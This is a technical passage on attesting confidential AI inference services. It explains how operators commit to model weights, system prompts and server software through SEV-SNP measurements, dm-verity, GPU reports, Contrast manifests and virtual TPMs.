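The competitor would now also have to guess the 32 random bytes, trying up to 2^256 values for each candidate prompt. The salt has to stay as secret as the prompt, so the operator stores both in one encrypted file, and a key service releases the key after attestation. The gateway then hashes the salt and prompt together and compares the result with the manifest. To let an auditor check the prompt, the operator must also share the salt. Each new prompt should have a new salt, or that auditor could use the old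 one to test guesses about later prompts.

The salt doesn't let the operator swap prompts, since that would require finding a second salt-prompt pair with the same hash. But ordinary users can no longer check what the prompt is, only that its entry hasn't changed since the last report they saw. If a user gets the model to recite its instructions, they still can't confirm the text without the salt.

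The salt in the weights entry has a different purpose and is public. Tinfoil's open-source packaging tool, *modelwrap* (2026), uses the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and revision as the dm-verity salt, so anyone who packages the same files gets the same root hash without asking for the salt. This also lets anyone test whether a supposedly private model is an unmodified public one. Weights that nobody else has can't be identified this way, because they are far too large to guess.

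### Why the weights are not launch pages

Loading the weights as measured pages would be slow, because the AMD Secure Processor must hash the pages one after another. At an assumed 200 MB per second, hashing 140 GB would add almost 12 minutes to every start before the guest ran its first instruction.

The host would also need the weights in readable form, because the AMD Secure Processor encrypts a page only when the host inserts it. This method therefore can't protect secret weights. The guest would also need 140 GB of ordinary memory for data that the server is about to copy to the GPUs.

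Tinfoil (2026) considered building the weights into the virtual machine's image, which would also tie them to the launch. The company kept the weights separate so that one image could serve every model, since much of the image is the same for all of them.

### Whole-file hashes and dm-verity

The guest can check the weights in two main ways. It can hash each file and compare the result with a list of expected hashes, or it can read the files from a dm-verity disk that checks each block.

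Whole-file hashing is easier to set up. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, provides checksums for the files, so users can compare a list in the manifest with the publisher's. But the host could return different data when the server rereads the files to load them. Linux keeps recently read files in memory, but when memory runs short it can discard them and read them from disk again. A safe version copies all 140 GB into protected memory, hashes the copy and loads the model from there.

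With dm-verity, the guest needs no such copy because the kernel checks each block as it arrives from disk. For 140 GB of weights, with 4 KiB blocks and 32-byte hashes, the tree has these layers (leaving aside the small overhead of a filesystem):

| Layer | Number of 4 KiB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the weight blocks | 267,029 |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 2,087 |
| Next layer | 17 |
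| Top block, from which the root hash comes | 1 |

The 269,134 hash blocks take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the weights' size. This agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured for its own models. The blocks can all stay on the host's disk.

Start-up time depends on the hardware. Suppose the disk delivers 5 GB per second and one processor core computes SHA-256 at 2 GB per second. Reading 140 GB then takes 28 seconds, and hashing it on one core takes 70 seconds. If several cores hash different files in parallel, the disk becomes the limit. If the guest rereads the files after hashing them, the two reads take 56 seconds and leave the gap described above.

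Tinfoil found that loading with dm-verity took about 80% longer than without checks when none of the data was in memory yet. At that ratio, the 28 seconds would become about 50, though the ratio may differ on other disks. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to improve such reads by roughly 35%. The guest kernel in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* is older, at version 6.18.5. Once the model is in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed.

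Someone also has to build the tree once. Tinfoil packaged a 183 GB model in 4 minutes and 5 seconds. At that rate, the 140 GB in the example would take just over three minutes.

| | Whole-file hashes | dm-verity disk |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on disk | The weights alone | About 1.1 GB more |
| Protected memory needed | Room for all 140 GB, to be safe | Only what the server uses while loading |
| When the guest finds a wrong byte | Before the server starts | When the server reads that block |
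| How users get the expected value | From the publisher's checksums | By rebuilding the disk image |

Linux offers a middle way called fs-verity. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, it builds a hash tree for a single file, makes the file read-only and checks every later read. It works with ext4, f2fs and btrfs. It doesn't cover filesystem metadata such as file names, so the guest still has to check that each name refers to a file with the expected hash.

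The example uses dm-verity. At boot, the guest opens the weights disk with these commands:

```
veritysetup open --no-superblock --hash=sha256 \
  --data-block-size=4096 --hash-block-size=4096 \
  --data-blocks=34179688 --salt=5d2e70…81bb \
  /dev/vdb weights /dev/vdc 9b1f04…c7e4
mount -o ro /dev/mapper/weights /weights
```

A dm-verity disk often has a header that lists the salt, the block sizes and the number of blocks, but the host could edit this header. With the option `--no-superblock`, the guest ignores the header and takes the salt and the number of blocks from the manifest. Tinfoil's software also avoids the header.

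Some settings weaken the check. According to *dm-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, `ignore_corruption` makes the kernel log a bad block but still hand it to the program. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each block only the first time it reads it, so it misses any change the host makes to that block afterwards. Users can rule out both settings only by inspecting how the measured boot code opens the disk.

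### The program that compares

In the example, the first program in the initial RAM disk enforces the manifest. It works in this order:

1. It copies the manifest into memory, hashes it, requests an attestation report and compares the hash with HOST_DATA.
2. It opens the weights disk with the root hash from the manifest.
3. It checks the report of each GPU.
4. It downloads the server image and checks it against the hash in the manifest.
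5. It starts vLLM with exactly the listed arguments, and the gateway checks the salted prompt.

If any check fails, the program stops the guest. If the program omits a check, the guest starts normally and HOST_DATA still matches the published manifest:

| Missing check | What the host can then do |
|---|---|
| Manifest against HOST_DATA | Deliver a different manifest |
| Weights | Attach a disk with the 8-bit model |
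| GPU reports | Attach a GPU whose memory it can read |
| Server image | Supply a server that stores conversations |
| Arguments | Shorten the context, or convert the weights to 8 bits |
| Prompt | Supply different instructions |

Users can find such an omission only by reading the program's source code. Because these checks run only at start-up, the program must also leave no way to replace the server later.

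NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers divides this work among the Kata agent, the Confidential Data Hub, NVRC and the snapshotter. NVRC is a small program that starts the guest. The snapshotter downloads container images and unpacks them inside the guest, so the host can't alter their contents along the way.

None of the components NVIDIA lists checks the weights against a manifest. An operator who adopts the design can include the weights in the container image, whose hash the execution policy fixes, or add a program to the image to check them. Including the weights adds 140 GB to the image and requires the operator to publish a new image for every new model.

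The architecture also affects where the operator can put the prompt. NVIDIA warns that the host can manipulate environment variables and ConfigMaps (settings that Kubernetes passes to containers) unless they arrive as sealed secrets through Trustee. An operator who puts the prompt in an ordinary ConfigMap therefore needs the gateway to check its hash.

NVIDIA wrote its designs mainly to keep weights secret from the company that runs the machine. In its *Architecture Summary*, for example, the model's provider supplies encrypted weights, and a service releases the key only after attestation. As with the encrypted storage in Parma, whoever holds the key could encrypt a different model. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted files can be part of the guest image, sit on separate storage or arrive from a download service after boot. If the files are in the image and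 the measurement covers the whole image, the measurement also commits to the weights. In the other two cases, users need a separate hash of the weights to know which model they get.

An operator can keep the weights secret and still commit to them. Tinfoil's packaging tool can build the dm-verity disk from the unencrypted weights and then encrypt the disk. The guest decrypts it with a key that it receives after attestation and checks the blocks against the root hash. Users don't see the weights but can confirm that the root hash, and so the model, is the same as last time.

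### The GPU's own report

After start-up, the weights and the users' conversations are in the GPU's memory, which SEV-SNP doesn't encrypt. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode for this. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, the GPU in this mode shields its protected memory from the host. Data travelling between the processor and the GPU is encrypted and protected against changes.

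The CPU's attestation report doesn't say whether the GPU is in this mode. The GPU produces a report of its own, and a verifier checks it against values that NVIDIA publishes. The results include these entries from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | The version of the GPU's driver, such as 550.90.07 |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | The version of the firmware on the GPU |
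| measres | Whether the GPU's measurements match the published ones |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match | Whether the report contains the random number that the verifier sent |

These entries describe the GPU and its software, not the model, so they stay the same if the operator loads different weights onto the same GPUs. The hash of the weights therefore still has to come from the CPU's side.

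The two reports must be linked, or the host could give the guest an unprotected GPU and forward a report from a protected one in another machine. The random number doesn't prevent this, because the host can send it to the other machine too. The guest therefore has to get the report over the protected connection that its driver opened to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a reference design in which only the guest has an NVIDIA driver.

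Measured code in the guest can make the link by checking the GPU. Tinfoil's boot program checks each GPU's report with NVIDIA's `nvattest` tool and aborts the boot if the check fails. Users who verify the launch digest know that this program ran, so they don't need to see a GPU report.

The other way is to send both reports to the verifier. In NVIDIA's design, programs in the guest collect the evidence from the CPU and the GPU, as a NVIDIA draft describes, and Trustee checks both before it releases a secret. An operator whose users want to check the GPU for themselves could use the following exchange:

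1. The user sends a random number.
2. The guest requests a GPU report that contains this number.
3. The guest hashes the GPU report together with the random number and its own public key, using SHA-512, and requests a CPU report with the 64-byte result in REPORT_DATA.
4. The user checks the signatures on both reports and recomputes the hash.

The user must still trust the guest's code to have queried the GPU it actually uses. The CPU report's launch digest covers that code. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format for the results of combined CPU and GPU checks on Azure, for Intel TDX guests with NVIDIA GPUs. The draft is for cases where the verifier must know that the processor, guest and GPUs belong together before it releases a secret.

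The GPU also adds to what users have to trust. Tinfoil (2025) states that its security depends on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. NVIDIA's container design requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, and a guest that uses more than one GPU is assigned all of them.

### Where Tinfoil commits its weight hash

Tinfoil's public inference service runs on SEV-SNP and TDX machines. On SEV-SNP it commits to its weights through the launch digest and doesn't use HOST_DATA. In Tinfoil's *Model weights*, a model's entry in the configuration file looks like this (with the long values shortened):

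```
models:
  - name: "gemma-4-31b-it"
    repo: "google/gemma-4-31B-it@419b2e…cd4f"
    mpk: "0900ca…76ab_62578683904_59fe97…2a11"
```

The `mpk` value begins with the dm-verity root hash. The number in the middle is the data size in bytes. It comes to 62.6 GB, which is about right for 31 billion parameters at two bytes each. The same file fixes the hash of the server image and the arguments for vLLM. The sample has no entry for an operator's system prompt.

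Tinfoil's 2026 article describes the root hash as part of the kernel command line. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* more exactly places it in the configuration file, whose hash is on the command line. The launch digest covers the root hash either way. Accordingly, Tinfoil's *Attestation document specifications* lists the launch measurement as the only value to compare for a SEV-SNP guest. REPORT_DATA carries the fingerprint of the guest's key for encrypted connections and, in the newer format, a second public key.

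Changing the weights requires a new release with a new launch digest. Users don't have to look up the digest because the company's client software fetches the expected value from GitHub and the public log.

Users of the shared service connect to a router, which runs in a separate guest from the model. The client software checks the router, and the router checks the model's guest before it forwards a request. The router's measured code contains a fixed list that matches each model to a GitHub repository, so Tinfoil can't assign a model to another repository without releasing a new router.

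However, the router looks up the latest release in that repository. If Tinfoil released a configuration there with 8-bit weights, the router would accept it without any change to its code. A user can pin a particular release of the router with a Tinfoil beta feature, but this fixes the list of repositories, not the release of each model. The switch to 8-bit weights would still be visible, since the configuration and its measurement are public. To find out which weights are in use, a user can query the router for the release it has verified for each model, open the configuration for that release and read the root hash. For a public model, they can also rebuild the disk image with Tinfoil's tool and compare.

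### What a user learns about an answer

Suppose a user of the example service has the manifest and knows the launch digest of a boot image whose source code makes all the checks. Their client verifies AMD's signature, the policy, the launch digest and HOST_DATA, and confirms that the encrypted connection uses the public key in REPORT_DATA. The client then sends a question, and the answer comes from a guest that started with the listed server program and arguments, and whose weights disk can return only the committed bytes. Since the user knows which server program the guest started with, they can also find out whether that program sends questions to another model or later loads other weights.

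That is good evidence about the service, but the attestation report contains nothing about the question or answer. If the user later shows someone the report and a saved conversation, that person can't tell whether the model wrote the text or the user made it up. Running the model again may not settle it, because language-model servers usually choose words partly at random. The answer may also be wrong even if the right model wrote it.

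*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that signs each answer. The protected environment produces two signatures, with a random number in each:

```
model signature  = Sign( Hash(weights), random number )
answer signature = Sign( Hash(system prompt, signed input,
                              model signature, output), random number )
```

A third party, such as a regulator, can check the signature and recompute the hashes to confirm that this model produced this output from this input. This requires the system prompt, which the operator may want to keep secret. The environment hashes the weights once, at start-up, and reuses that hash for every answer, so the signature is reliable only if the software computes each answer with the weights it hashed.

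## Contrast: one manifest for many virtual machines

A chat service may need several guests. The operator from the previous section might run the gateway and vLLM in one pod and store users' conversation histories in another. Each pod has its own HOST_DATA, so a user who wants to check the whole service has to check every pod, and check again whenever Kubernetes restarts one or adds a copy. Contrast, the container product from Edgeless Systems, puts the expected values for all pods into one JSON file, which it also calls a manifest. This manifest lists the hashes of the pods' init-data documents, not the weights or prompts themselves, but the policies in those documents can fix both.

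A program called the Coordinator runs in its own guest and checks every pod against the manifest, so the user only has to check the Coordinator.

### The order of trust

1. The user installs Contrast's command-line tool. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, the tool is the root of trust for the whole deployment because its build contains the reference values for the Coordinator.
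2. The tool requests an attestation report from the Coordinator and checks its signature, launch digest and init-data hash. It also checks that REPORT_DATA holds a hash of its random number and the Coordinator's public key.
3. The Coordinator sends its current manifest over this connection, and the tool compares it with the user's own copy.
4. When a pod starts, a small program called the Initializer sends the pod's report to the Coordinator. The Coordinator compares the launch digest with the manifest's reference values and looks for HOST_DATA on its list of permitted hashes. If both match, it issues the pod a certificate.
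5. The user connects to the chat pod and checks that its certificate comes from the Coordinator.

If the operator gives users a doctored copy of the tool, it can accept any Coordinator, and the remaining steps are worthless.

The user's copy of the manifest matters just as much. Edgeless Systems' *Deployment verification* says the tool checks the Coordinator against reference values in the manifest file, not values built into the tool. Both accounts can be true if the tool writes its built-in values into the manifest when generating it. In that case, a user who downloads the operator's manifest also trusts the operator to supply the correct reference values for the Coordinator. Edgeless Systems tells users to obtain the operator's Kubernetes files, review them, and generate the manifest themselves with the same version of Contrast. The result should match the operator's manifest byte for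 byte.

### The initdata-processor

In Contrast, a program called the initdata-processor checks the guest's init-data before the Kata agent starts. It finds the init-data document on a special disk, hashes it with SHA-256 and compares the result with HOST_DATA in an attestation report. If they differ, it aborts. Otherwise it copies the execution policy to a protected location, where the agent reads it. As with Confidential Containers, an operator should test what happens if the host attaches no document.

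In the older version 1.6, according to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, the host's runtime sent the policy to an agent that was already running, and the agent compared the policy's hash with HOST_DATA. Edgeless Systems documented that version 1.10 still put the hash of the policy itself into the field. By version 1.15, the field held a hash of the init-data document that contains the policy, according to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*.

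| | Version 1.10 | Version 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| HOST_DATA | Hash of the Kata policy | SHA-256 hash of the init-data document |
| What a user must hash to reproduce it | The policy | The whole document, including the lines around the policy |

The instructions for version 1.11 were still titled *Generate policy annotations and manifest*, so the documentation changed between 1.11 and 1.15. An operator who upgrades across that change gets a new HOST_DATA value for every pod, even if no prompt or program has changed. The manifest's list is still called `Policies`, although its entries are now hashes of init-data documents.

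### What the manifest covers

A manifest for the chat service might look like this (shortened, with invented values):

```
{
  "Policies": {
    "a41c09…77de": { "SANs": ["coordinator"], "Role": "coordinator" },
    "3be870…12fa": { "SANs": ["chat"],    "WorkloadSecretID": "chat" },
    "c95d2e…640b": { "SANs": ["history"], "WorkloadSecretID": "history" }
  },
  "ReferenceValues": {
    "snp": [{ "ProductName": "Genoa",
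              "TrustedMeasurement": "58f1aa…e903" }]
  },
  "WorkloadOwnerPubKeys":  ["04b7…"],
  "SeedshareOwnerPubKeys": ["3082…"]
}
```

The SANs are the names the Coordinator writes into a pod's certificate. If two policies share the name "chat", a user can't tell from the name alone which policy a pod is running under, so users should check for duplicate names.

`TrustedMeasurement` is the expected launch digest. As in SNPGuard's integrity-only workflow, it also covers the root filesystem, which here holds Contrast's own programs. Pods with different software can therefore share one reference value. According to Edgeless Systems' *The manifest*, which describes an unreleased version, Contrast can also calculate the digests for machines with up to 220 virtual processors from the digest for a machine with one. The earlier example with two machine sizes and two processor models would then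 need two reference values instead of four.

The policies contain most of what matters to a user of an AI service. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains that the tool derives them from the Kubernetes files and fixes the hash of each container image, the command, its arguments and the permitted environment variables. There are gaps, however. The host can start containers in any order or leave one out, and it can omit an environment variable. The policy also doesn't check the contents of mounted volumes, including ConfigMaps. Where the operator puts the system prompt therefore makes a difference:

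| Location of the prompt | What the host can do to it |
|---|---|
| Command-line argument | Nothing, as the policy fixes it |
| Environment variable | Omit it, but not change it |
| ConfigMap mounted as a file | Replace it |

If the prompt is in an environment variable, the gateway should refuse to start without it. Since init-data isn't confidential, a secret prompt should appear in the policy only as a salted hash.

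Weights on a separate disk have the same problem as a mounted ConfigMap. Edgeless Systems' *Planned features and limitations* warns that such disks come from the untrusted environment. The operator can still commit to the weights through the image's hash or a root hash in the arguments, as with any init-data policy.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Suppose the prompt is an argument to the gateway, and the operator changes "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are a careful assistant".

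1. The operator edits the Kubernetes file and runs `contrast generate`. The tool writes a new policy, wraps it in a new init-data document and produces a new manifest.
2. The operator runs `contrast set` to send the manifest to the Coordinator. The Coordinator checks that the operator holds an approved key, adopts the manifest and creates a new certificate authority for the pods, called the mesh CA.
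3. The operator applies the edited file and restarts the pods. The host puts the new hash into HOST_DATA, and the initdata-processor checks it.
4. The Initializer sends the new pod's report to the Coordinator, which finds the hash in the new manifest and issues a certificate.

If the operator replaces the model, the values that change depend on where its weights are:

| Value | New prompt | New weights in the image | New weights on an unchecked disk |
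|---|---|---|---|
| Chat pod's HOST_DATA | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Chat pod's launch digest | Same | Same | Same |
| `Policies` in the manifest | One new hash | One new hash | Same |
| `ReferenceValues` in the manifest | Same | Same | Same |
| Coordinator's launch digest and HOST_DATA | Same | Same | Same |

The Coordinator doesn't stop pods that are already running. The old chat pod keeps its prompt, HOST_DATA and certificate until the operator restarts it. A user with the old mesh certificate can still connect to it and gets the prompt they verified. Once the new pod takes over, that user's certificate check fails, and `contrast verify` also fails because the Coordinator's manifest no longer matches the user's copy. The user then needs the operator's new files to continue. The certificate check can also fail when the prompt hasn't changed. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* notes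 that an operator can set the same manifest again just to renew the certificates.

After an update, the new pod can still read the old conversation histories if its `WorkloadSecretID` stays the same, because the Coordinator derives each pod's storage secret from that identifier and a master secret called the secret seed. A pod that relies on a key derived from HOST_DATA could not read them after an update. But whoever approves manifests can also give a different program access to users' histories.

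### Who can approve an update

The manifest lists the public keys of its workload owners, and anyone who holds a matching private key can replace the manifest. By default, `contrast generate` creates one key and saves it in the operator's working directory. Adding a user's key would let that user submit manifests but not block the operator's. This differs from Microsoft's CCF, where members vote on new values.

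The owner can keep the key in a separate security device and sign an update there. The signature covers the new manifest and a hash of the latest entry in the manifest history. With the `--atomic` option, the Coordinator accepts the update only if its current manifest history matches the one the owner expected. Without this option, one owner can accidentally overwrite another's change.

An operator can also give up the right to change the manifest by using `--disable-updates`. The tool then leaves the list of owners empty, and the Coordinator accepts no further manifests. A chat service set up this way needs a new deployment each time its prompt changes.

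### Earlier manifests

Earlier manifests normally stay visible. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* explains that the Coordinator stores every manifest in the cluster under its SHA-256 hash. Each entry in the history refers to a manifest and to the previous entry, and the Coordinator signs the latest entry. If the host edits an old manifest, its hash no longer matches the one it was stored under.

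`contrast verify` saves the whole history of manifests, but only the current manifest's init-data documents. The user can therefore see that an earlier prompt had a different policy hash, but can read that prompt only if they kept the old init-data document or get it from someone else.

An administrator can delete the history with one `kubectl` command, and it also disappears if someone removes the Coordinator's resource from the cluster. A new Coordinator then waits for a first manifest, and users who arrive later see a history that starts with that manifest. Someone could also restore an older entry. Its signature remains valid, so a restarted Coordinator can't detect from the signature alone that a newer entry existed.

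The operator may also be able to forge the history. The signing key comes from the secret seed. If the Coordinator restarts while no other copy of it is running, the holder of the seed-share key uses the tool to decrypt the seed and send it to the Coordinator. `contrast generate` gives the operator this key too. Someone who has the seed and can write to the cluster's storage could, in principle, sign a different history and have a restarted Coordinator load it. Users can protect themselves against all of this by saving the manifests and the latest history hash each time they verify, and checking that the next history contains them.

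### AMD's signature and the Coordinator's word

The Coordinator receives the manifest after launch, and its software keeps track of which manifest is in force. Its launch digest and HOST_DATA stay the same through every manifest update, so AMD's signature on the Coordinator's report doesn't cover the manifest.

| What a user wants to know | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Coordinator's guest started with the expected image and policy | Launch digest and HOST_DATA in a report that AMD's hardware signs |
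| The connection ends in that guest | REPORT_DATA in the same report |
| Which manifest is in force, and which came before | The Coordinator's software |
| An approved key authorised the update | The Coordinator's software |
| The chat pod started with a permitted policy | AMD's hardware signs the pod's report, but the Coordinator checks it and gives the user a certificate |

In the normal procedure, a user never sees the chat pod's own report. If a bug in the Coordinator makes it accept the wrong HOST_DATA, the user gets a valid certificate for a pod with a different prompt. To give users hardware-signed evidence about the model's guest, an operator would also have to offer them that pod's report.

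Edgeless Systems derives the public key for each pod's Identity Block from the block and a fixed signature, so nobody holds a private key that could approve another image. Users therefore don't have to trust a signature from Edgeless Systems at this point.

### Privatemode

Edgeless Systems also offers an AI inference service, Privatemode, which older documents call Continuum. The company states that all Continuum workloads run in SEV-SNP guests. The service establishes trust in the same order as Contrast, with an attestation service in place of the Coordinator and workers that run the models. As Edgeless Systems describes it, an administrator verifies the attestation service and gives it a manifest, and the workers then send their reports to the attestation service. Workers that pass verification receive secrets for handling users' requests. The user runs a proxy that establishes trust in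 the service, exchanges encryption secrets through the attestation service and encrypts each prompt before sending it.

These documents focus on keeping prompts private. In the Continuum design, administrators configured the AI code through an interface on the workers. If that code arrived after launch, a worker's launch digest and HOST_DATA might not identify it or the model it loaded. Edgeless Systems uses sandboxing as well as attestation to stop the service from leaking data, but a sandbox doesn't show which model answers the prompts.

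Users have more information about the trusted components. Edgeless Systems' *Privatemode AI* provides their source code under a licence that lets people inspect and build it for verification, and describes the build as reproducible.

According to a 2024 copy of its instructions, Edgeless Systems' *continuum-proxy* by default updates its manifest whenever the service's manifest changes. Users don't have to do anything when Edgeless Systems releases a security fix, but they can easily miss a change and can't review the new manifest before their proxy accepts it. The option `--disableUpdate` turns off automatic updates, and `--manifestPath` lets users supply a manifest file that they have checked themselves.

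## Recording what is loaded after launch: virtual TPMs

Contrast's Coordinator keeps the history of its manifests in software because a SEV-SNP report has no field for events after launch. A single model server has the same problem as soon as its operator wants to change something without a restart. Suppose the chat service with Llama 3.3 70B starts on Monday, and by Friday the following has happened:

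- An administrator has replaced the weights with the 8-bit version.
- The server has loaded an adapter at a customer's request. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to one task, such as drafting contracts. vLLM can load one while it is running if the operator allows it.
- The operator has edited the system prompt on an administration page, and the gateway now uses the new text.
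- In the middle of a session, the gateway has given the model a tool, a program that searches the user's e-mail.
- The operator has added a content filter and claims that it was there before the e-mail tool. A list of what is loaded on Friday can't settle which came first.

The launch digest and HOST_DATA are the same on Friday as on Monday. The boot code in the earlier example avoids the problem by preventing such changes. Operators who want to allow them have four options.

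### Four responses to a change

The operator can write a new manifest and start a new guest, whose HOST_DATA covers the change. This gives users the best evidence, because AMD's hardware signs the new value. But the server has to load 140 GB of weights again and loses every conversation it held in memory, so a restart is impractical for a small change such as giving one user a new tool. Red Hat explains that under QEMU, a SEV-SNP guest terminated if anyone tried to reset it, until version 11.0 added support for resets. HOST_DATA is one of QEMU's launch settings, so an operator who wants a new value should start a new QEMU process rather than reset the guest. Restarts may also be slower on Google Cloud from August 2026 because of longer boot times for SEV-SNP guests, according to its release notes, with a fix expected by November.

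The operator can list every permitted value in the committed policy, as with Parma's execution policies. If the policy lists eight adapters and the server may load any combination of them, there are 256 possible states, and the report looks the same in all of them. That is fine for users who would accept any of the eight. Listing values doesn't work for a prompt that hasn't been written yet. The manifest could instead contain a public key, and the gateway could accept any prompt whose signature verifies against that key, but the report would then show only who may change the prompt, not its text.

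The guest can put the hash of the new value in REPORT_DATA. The AMD Secure Processor copies those 64 bytes into the report it signs but doesn't store them, so the next report starts with an empty field. If the server runs model A at 9:00, switches to B at 10:00 and returns to A at 11:00, a user who requests reports at 9:30 and 11:30 sees A both times. The guest could instead send a running hash of every change, which would record the switch to B. But the running hash is in the guest's ordinary memory, so an intruder who controls the guest's operating system can set it back to its 9:30 value, and AMD's signature on the next report will still be valid. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a host can also throttle a guest's access to the AMD Secure Processor, which limits how often the guest can request reports.

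A virtual TPM keeps the running hash where the operating system can't set it back.

| Response | What users learn about the change | What keeps the record | Does the service stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The exact new value | AMD's hardware, in the new launch fields | Yes |
| List permitted values | The new value is one of those on the list | Nothing | No |
| REPORT_DATA | What the guest's software claims at that moment | The guest's ordinary software, if it keeps one | No |
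| Virtual TPM | An ordered list of the changes that the guest's software recorded | The virtual TPM | No |

Software can only extend a TPM's registers, as with PCR 8 on peer pods. If the chat service records its weights, its first prompt and an adapter, the register goes through these values:

```
R0 = 32 zero bytes
R1 = SHA-256( R0 | hash of weights )
R2 = SHA-256( R1 | hash of prompt )
R3 = SHA-256( R2 | hash of adapter )
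```

The TPM stores only R3. The guest writes the three hashes to an ordinary log file and sends it to any verifier who asks, and the verifier recomputes R3 from the log. If someone deletes the adapter's hash from the log or moves it ahead of the prompt's, the recomputed value no longer matches the one in the TPM.

On a standard PC TPM, software can reset registers 16 and 23 to zero, so the log should use a different register. Google's Confidential Space, a product for running containers in protected virtual machines, uses register 13 for its workload and configuration.

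### The 2023 e-vTPM design

Cloud companies traditionally emulate a virtual machine's TPM on the host. Under SEV-SNP's threat model, such a TPM can't be trusted, because a hostile host could write any value into its registers. If the TPM runs as an ordinary program in the guest, an intruder in the guest can do the same. Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, ran the TPM at VMPL 0, the most privileged level in the guest, and the firmware and Linux at VMPL 1. The processor stops code at VMPL 1 from accessing the TPM's memory. The small program at VMPL 0 that contains the TPM is a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM).

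A physical TPM keeps the same keys for its lifetime. To do the same, a virtual TPM would have to save its keys on a disk that the host controls, and the host could return an old copy. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this with an ephemeral virtual TPM (the "e" in e-vTPM), which saves nothing and generates new keys at every boot.

New keys create a problem of identity. A manufacturer normally signs a certificate for a TPM's endorsement key, the key that identifies the chip, but nobody can sign one for a key that is a second old. The launch digest doesn't identify the key either. As Ruocco, one of the co-authors, points out in a set of slides, two virtual TPMs with different keys have the same digest. The design therefore uses REPORT_DATA:

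1. The host launches the guest with the SVSM and the firmware, and the launch digest covers both.
2. The SVSM creates an endorsement key from the processor's hardware random numbers, which the host can't influence.
3. It requests a report with the hash of the public key in REPORT_DATA. The report also records the privilege level of the software that asked, in this case 0.
4. It stores the report in the slot where a TPM normally keeps its certificate.
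5. While the guest boots and runs, its software extends the registers.
6. A verifier checks the report and the endorsement key, then confirms that the TPM's signing key belongs to the same TPM. For that, it sends a secret that only this TPM can decrypt.
7. The verifier sends a random number and a list of registers. The TPM signs both together with the registers' values, which produces a quote. The guest adds its logs, and the verifier recomputes the registers from them.

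For steps 6 and 7 they used Keylime, an open-source attestation program. It needed only small changes, mainly to make it accept a SEV-SNP report in place of the certificate.

An intruder in the guest could start a fake TPM and send all commands to it. The fake doesn't have the real signing key, so its quotes fail verification. The intruder could then request a fresh report containing the hash of the fake's key, but that report would show VMPL 1, so the verifier has to check that the level is 0. Reusing a report from an earlier boot wouldn't work, because it contains the hash of a different endorsement key.

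A hostile host can also launch the guest without any SVSM, so that Linux itself runs at VMPL 0 and can request reports at that level for a fake TPM. Only the launch digest in those reports would be wrong, so a verifier needs to check it as well as the privilege level.

The virtual TPM derives its keys from random seeds, so anyone who can guess the seeds can recreate the keys and forge quotes. Narayanan and colleagues recall a bug in AMD processors that made the random-number instruction return a constant. They suggest mixing in a key that the AMD Secure Processor derives for the guest.

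They also measured the speed of four TPM operations on a server with two AMD EPYC 7543 processors, running each one 3,000 times in each of three rounds. They compared the results with those from QEMU's host-side TPM and from a physical Nuvoton chip in another machine.

| Operation | Delay compared with QEMU's TPM | Time on the physical chip | Physical chip compared with the e-vTPM |
|---|---|---|---|
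| Read the registers | 5 times shorter | 30 ms | 9,000 times slower |
| Extend a register | 1.8 times shorter | 9.4 ms | 3,900 times slower |
| Produce a quote | 5 times shorter | 262 ms | 25,000 times slower |
| Create a key | 3.5 times shorter | 193 ms | 25,000 times slower |

Both virtual TPMs go through the hypervisor, but QEMU's also forwards each command to a separate program, which explains the gap between them. The speedup over the physical chip is harder to believe. If a quote takes 262 milliseconds on the chip and the e-vTPM is 25,000 times faster, the e-vTPM produces a quote in about 10 microseconds. That is very little time for a digital signature and two switches through the hypervisor, and the same passage of the paper calls physical TPMs only "an order of magnitude slower" in general. The difference hardly matters for an AI service, since hashing an adapter of several hundred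 megabytes takes far longer than even the physical chip's 9.4 milliseconds.

### What reaches the registers

A virtual TPM records only what the guest's software sends to it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can do part of this automatically by hashing programs and kernel modules before they run and extending a register with each hash. Prompts that arrive over the network and tools that the gateway adds to a session aren't program files, so the gateway has to record them. The program that opens the weights disk has to record the root hash. Both should extend the register before using the new item, because a harmful adapter or tool could otherwise take over the program before it makes the entry.

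An intruder who takes over the kernel can load a different model without recording it, but can't remove earlier entries, which may include the program with the security hole. Narayanan and colleagues exclude three kinds of attack that matter here: changing a file between its measurement and its use, injecting code through eBPF (a Linux feature for running small programs in the kernel), and exploiting bugs in a running program. If someone uses a bug in vLLM to overwrite the weights in memory, the registers don't change.

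They also assume that the TPM's own code has no bugs. They added 1,500 lines of code, a small C library, the WolfSSL cryptography library and Microsoft's reference TPM to an existing SVSM written in Rust.

The record ends when the guest stops. An operator can hide what happened earlier by restarting the guest, which resets the registers. The restart also creates a new endorsement key, so a user who saved the old one can tell that part of the history is missing, but not what it contained.

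New keys also make it harder to store secret weights, because a TPM can't decrypt data the owner encrypted for an earlier one. In the 2023 design, the owner encrypts the disk key with an intermediate key, and the encrypted disk key can be stored openly in the initial RAM disk. After each boot, the owner attests the guest, encrypts the intermediate key for the new TPM and sends it to the guest.

### AMD's SVSM specification

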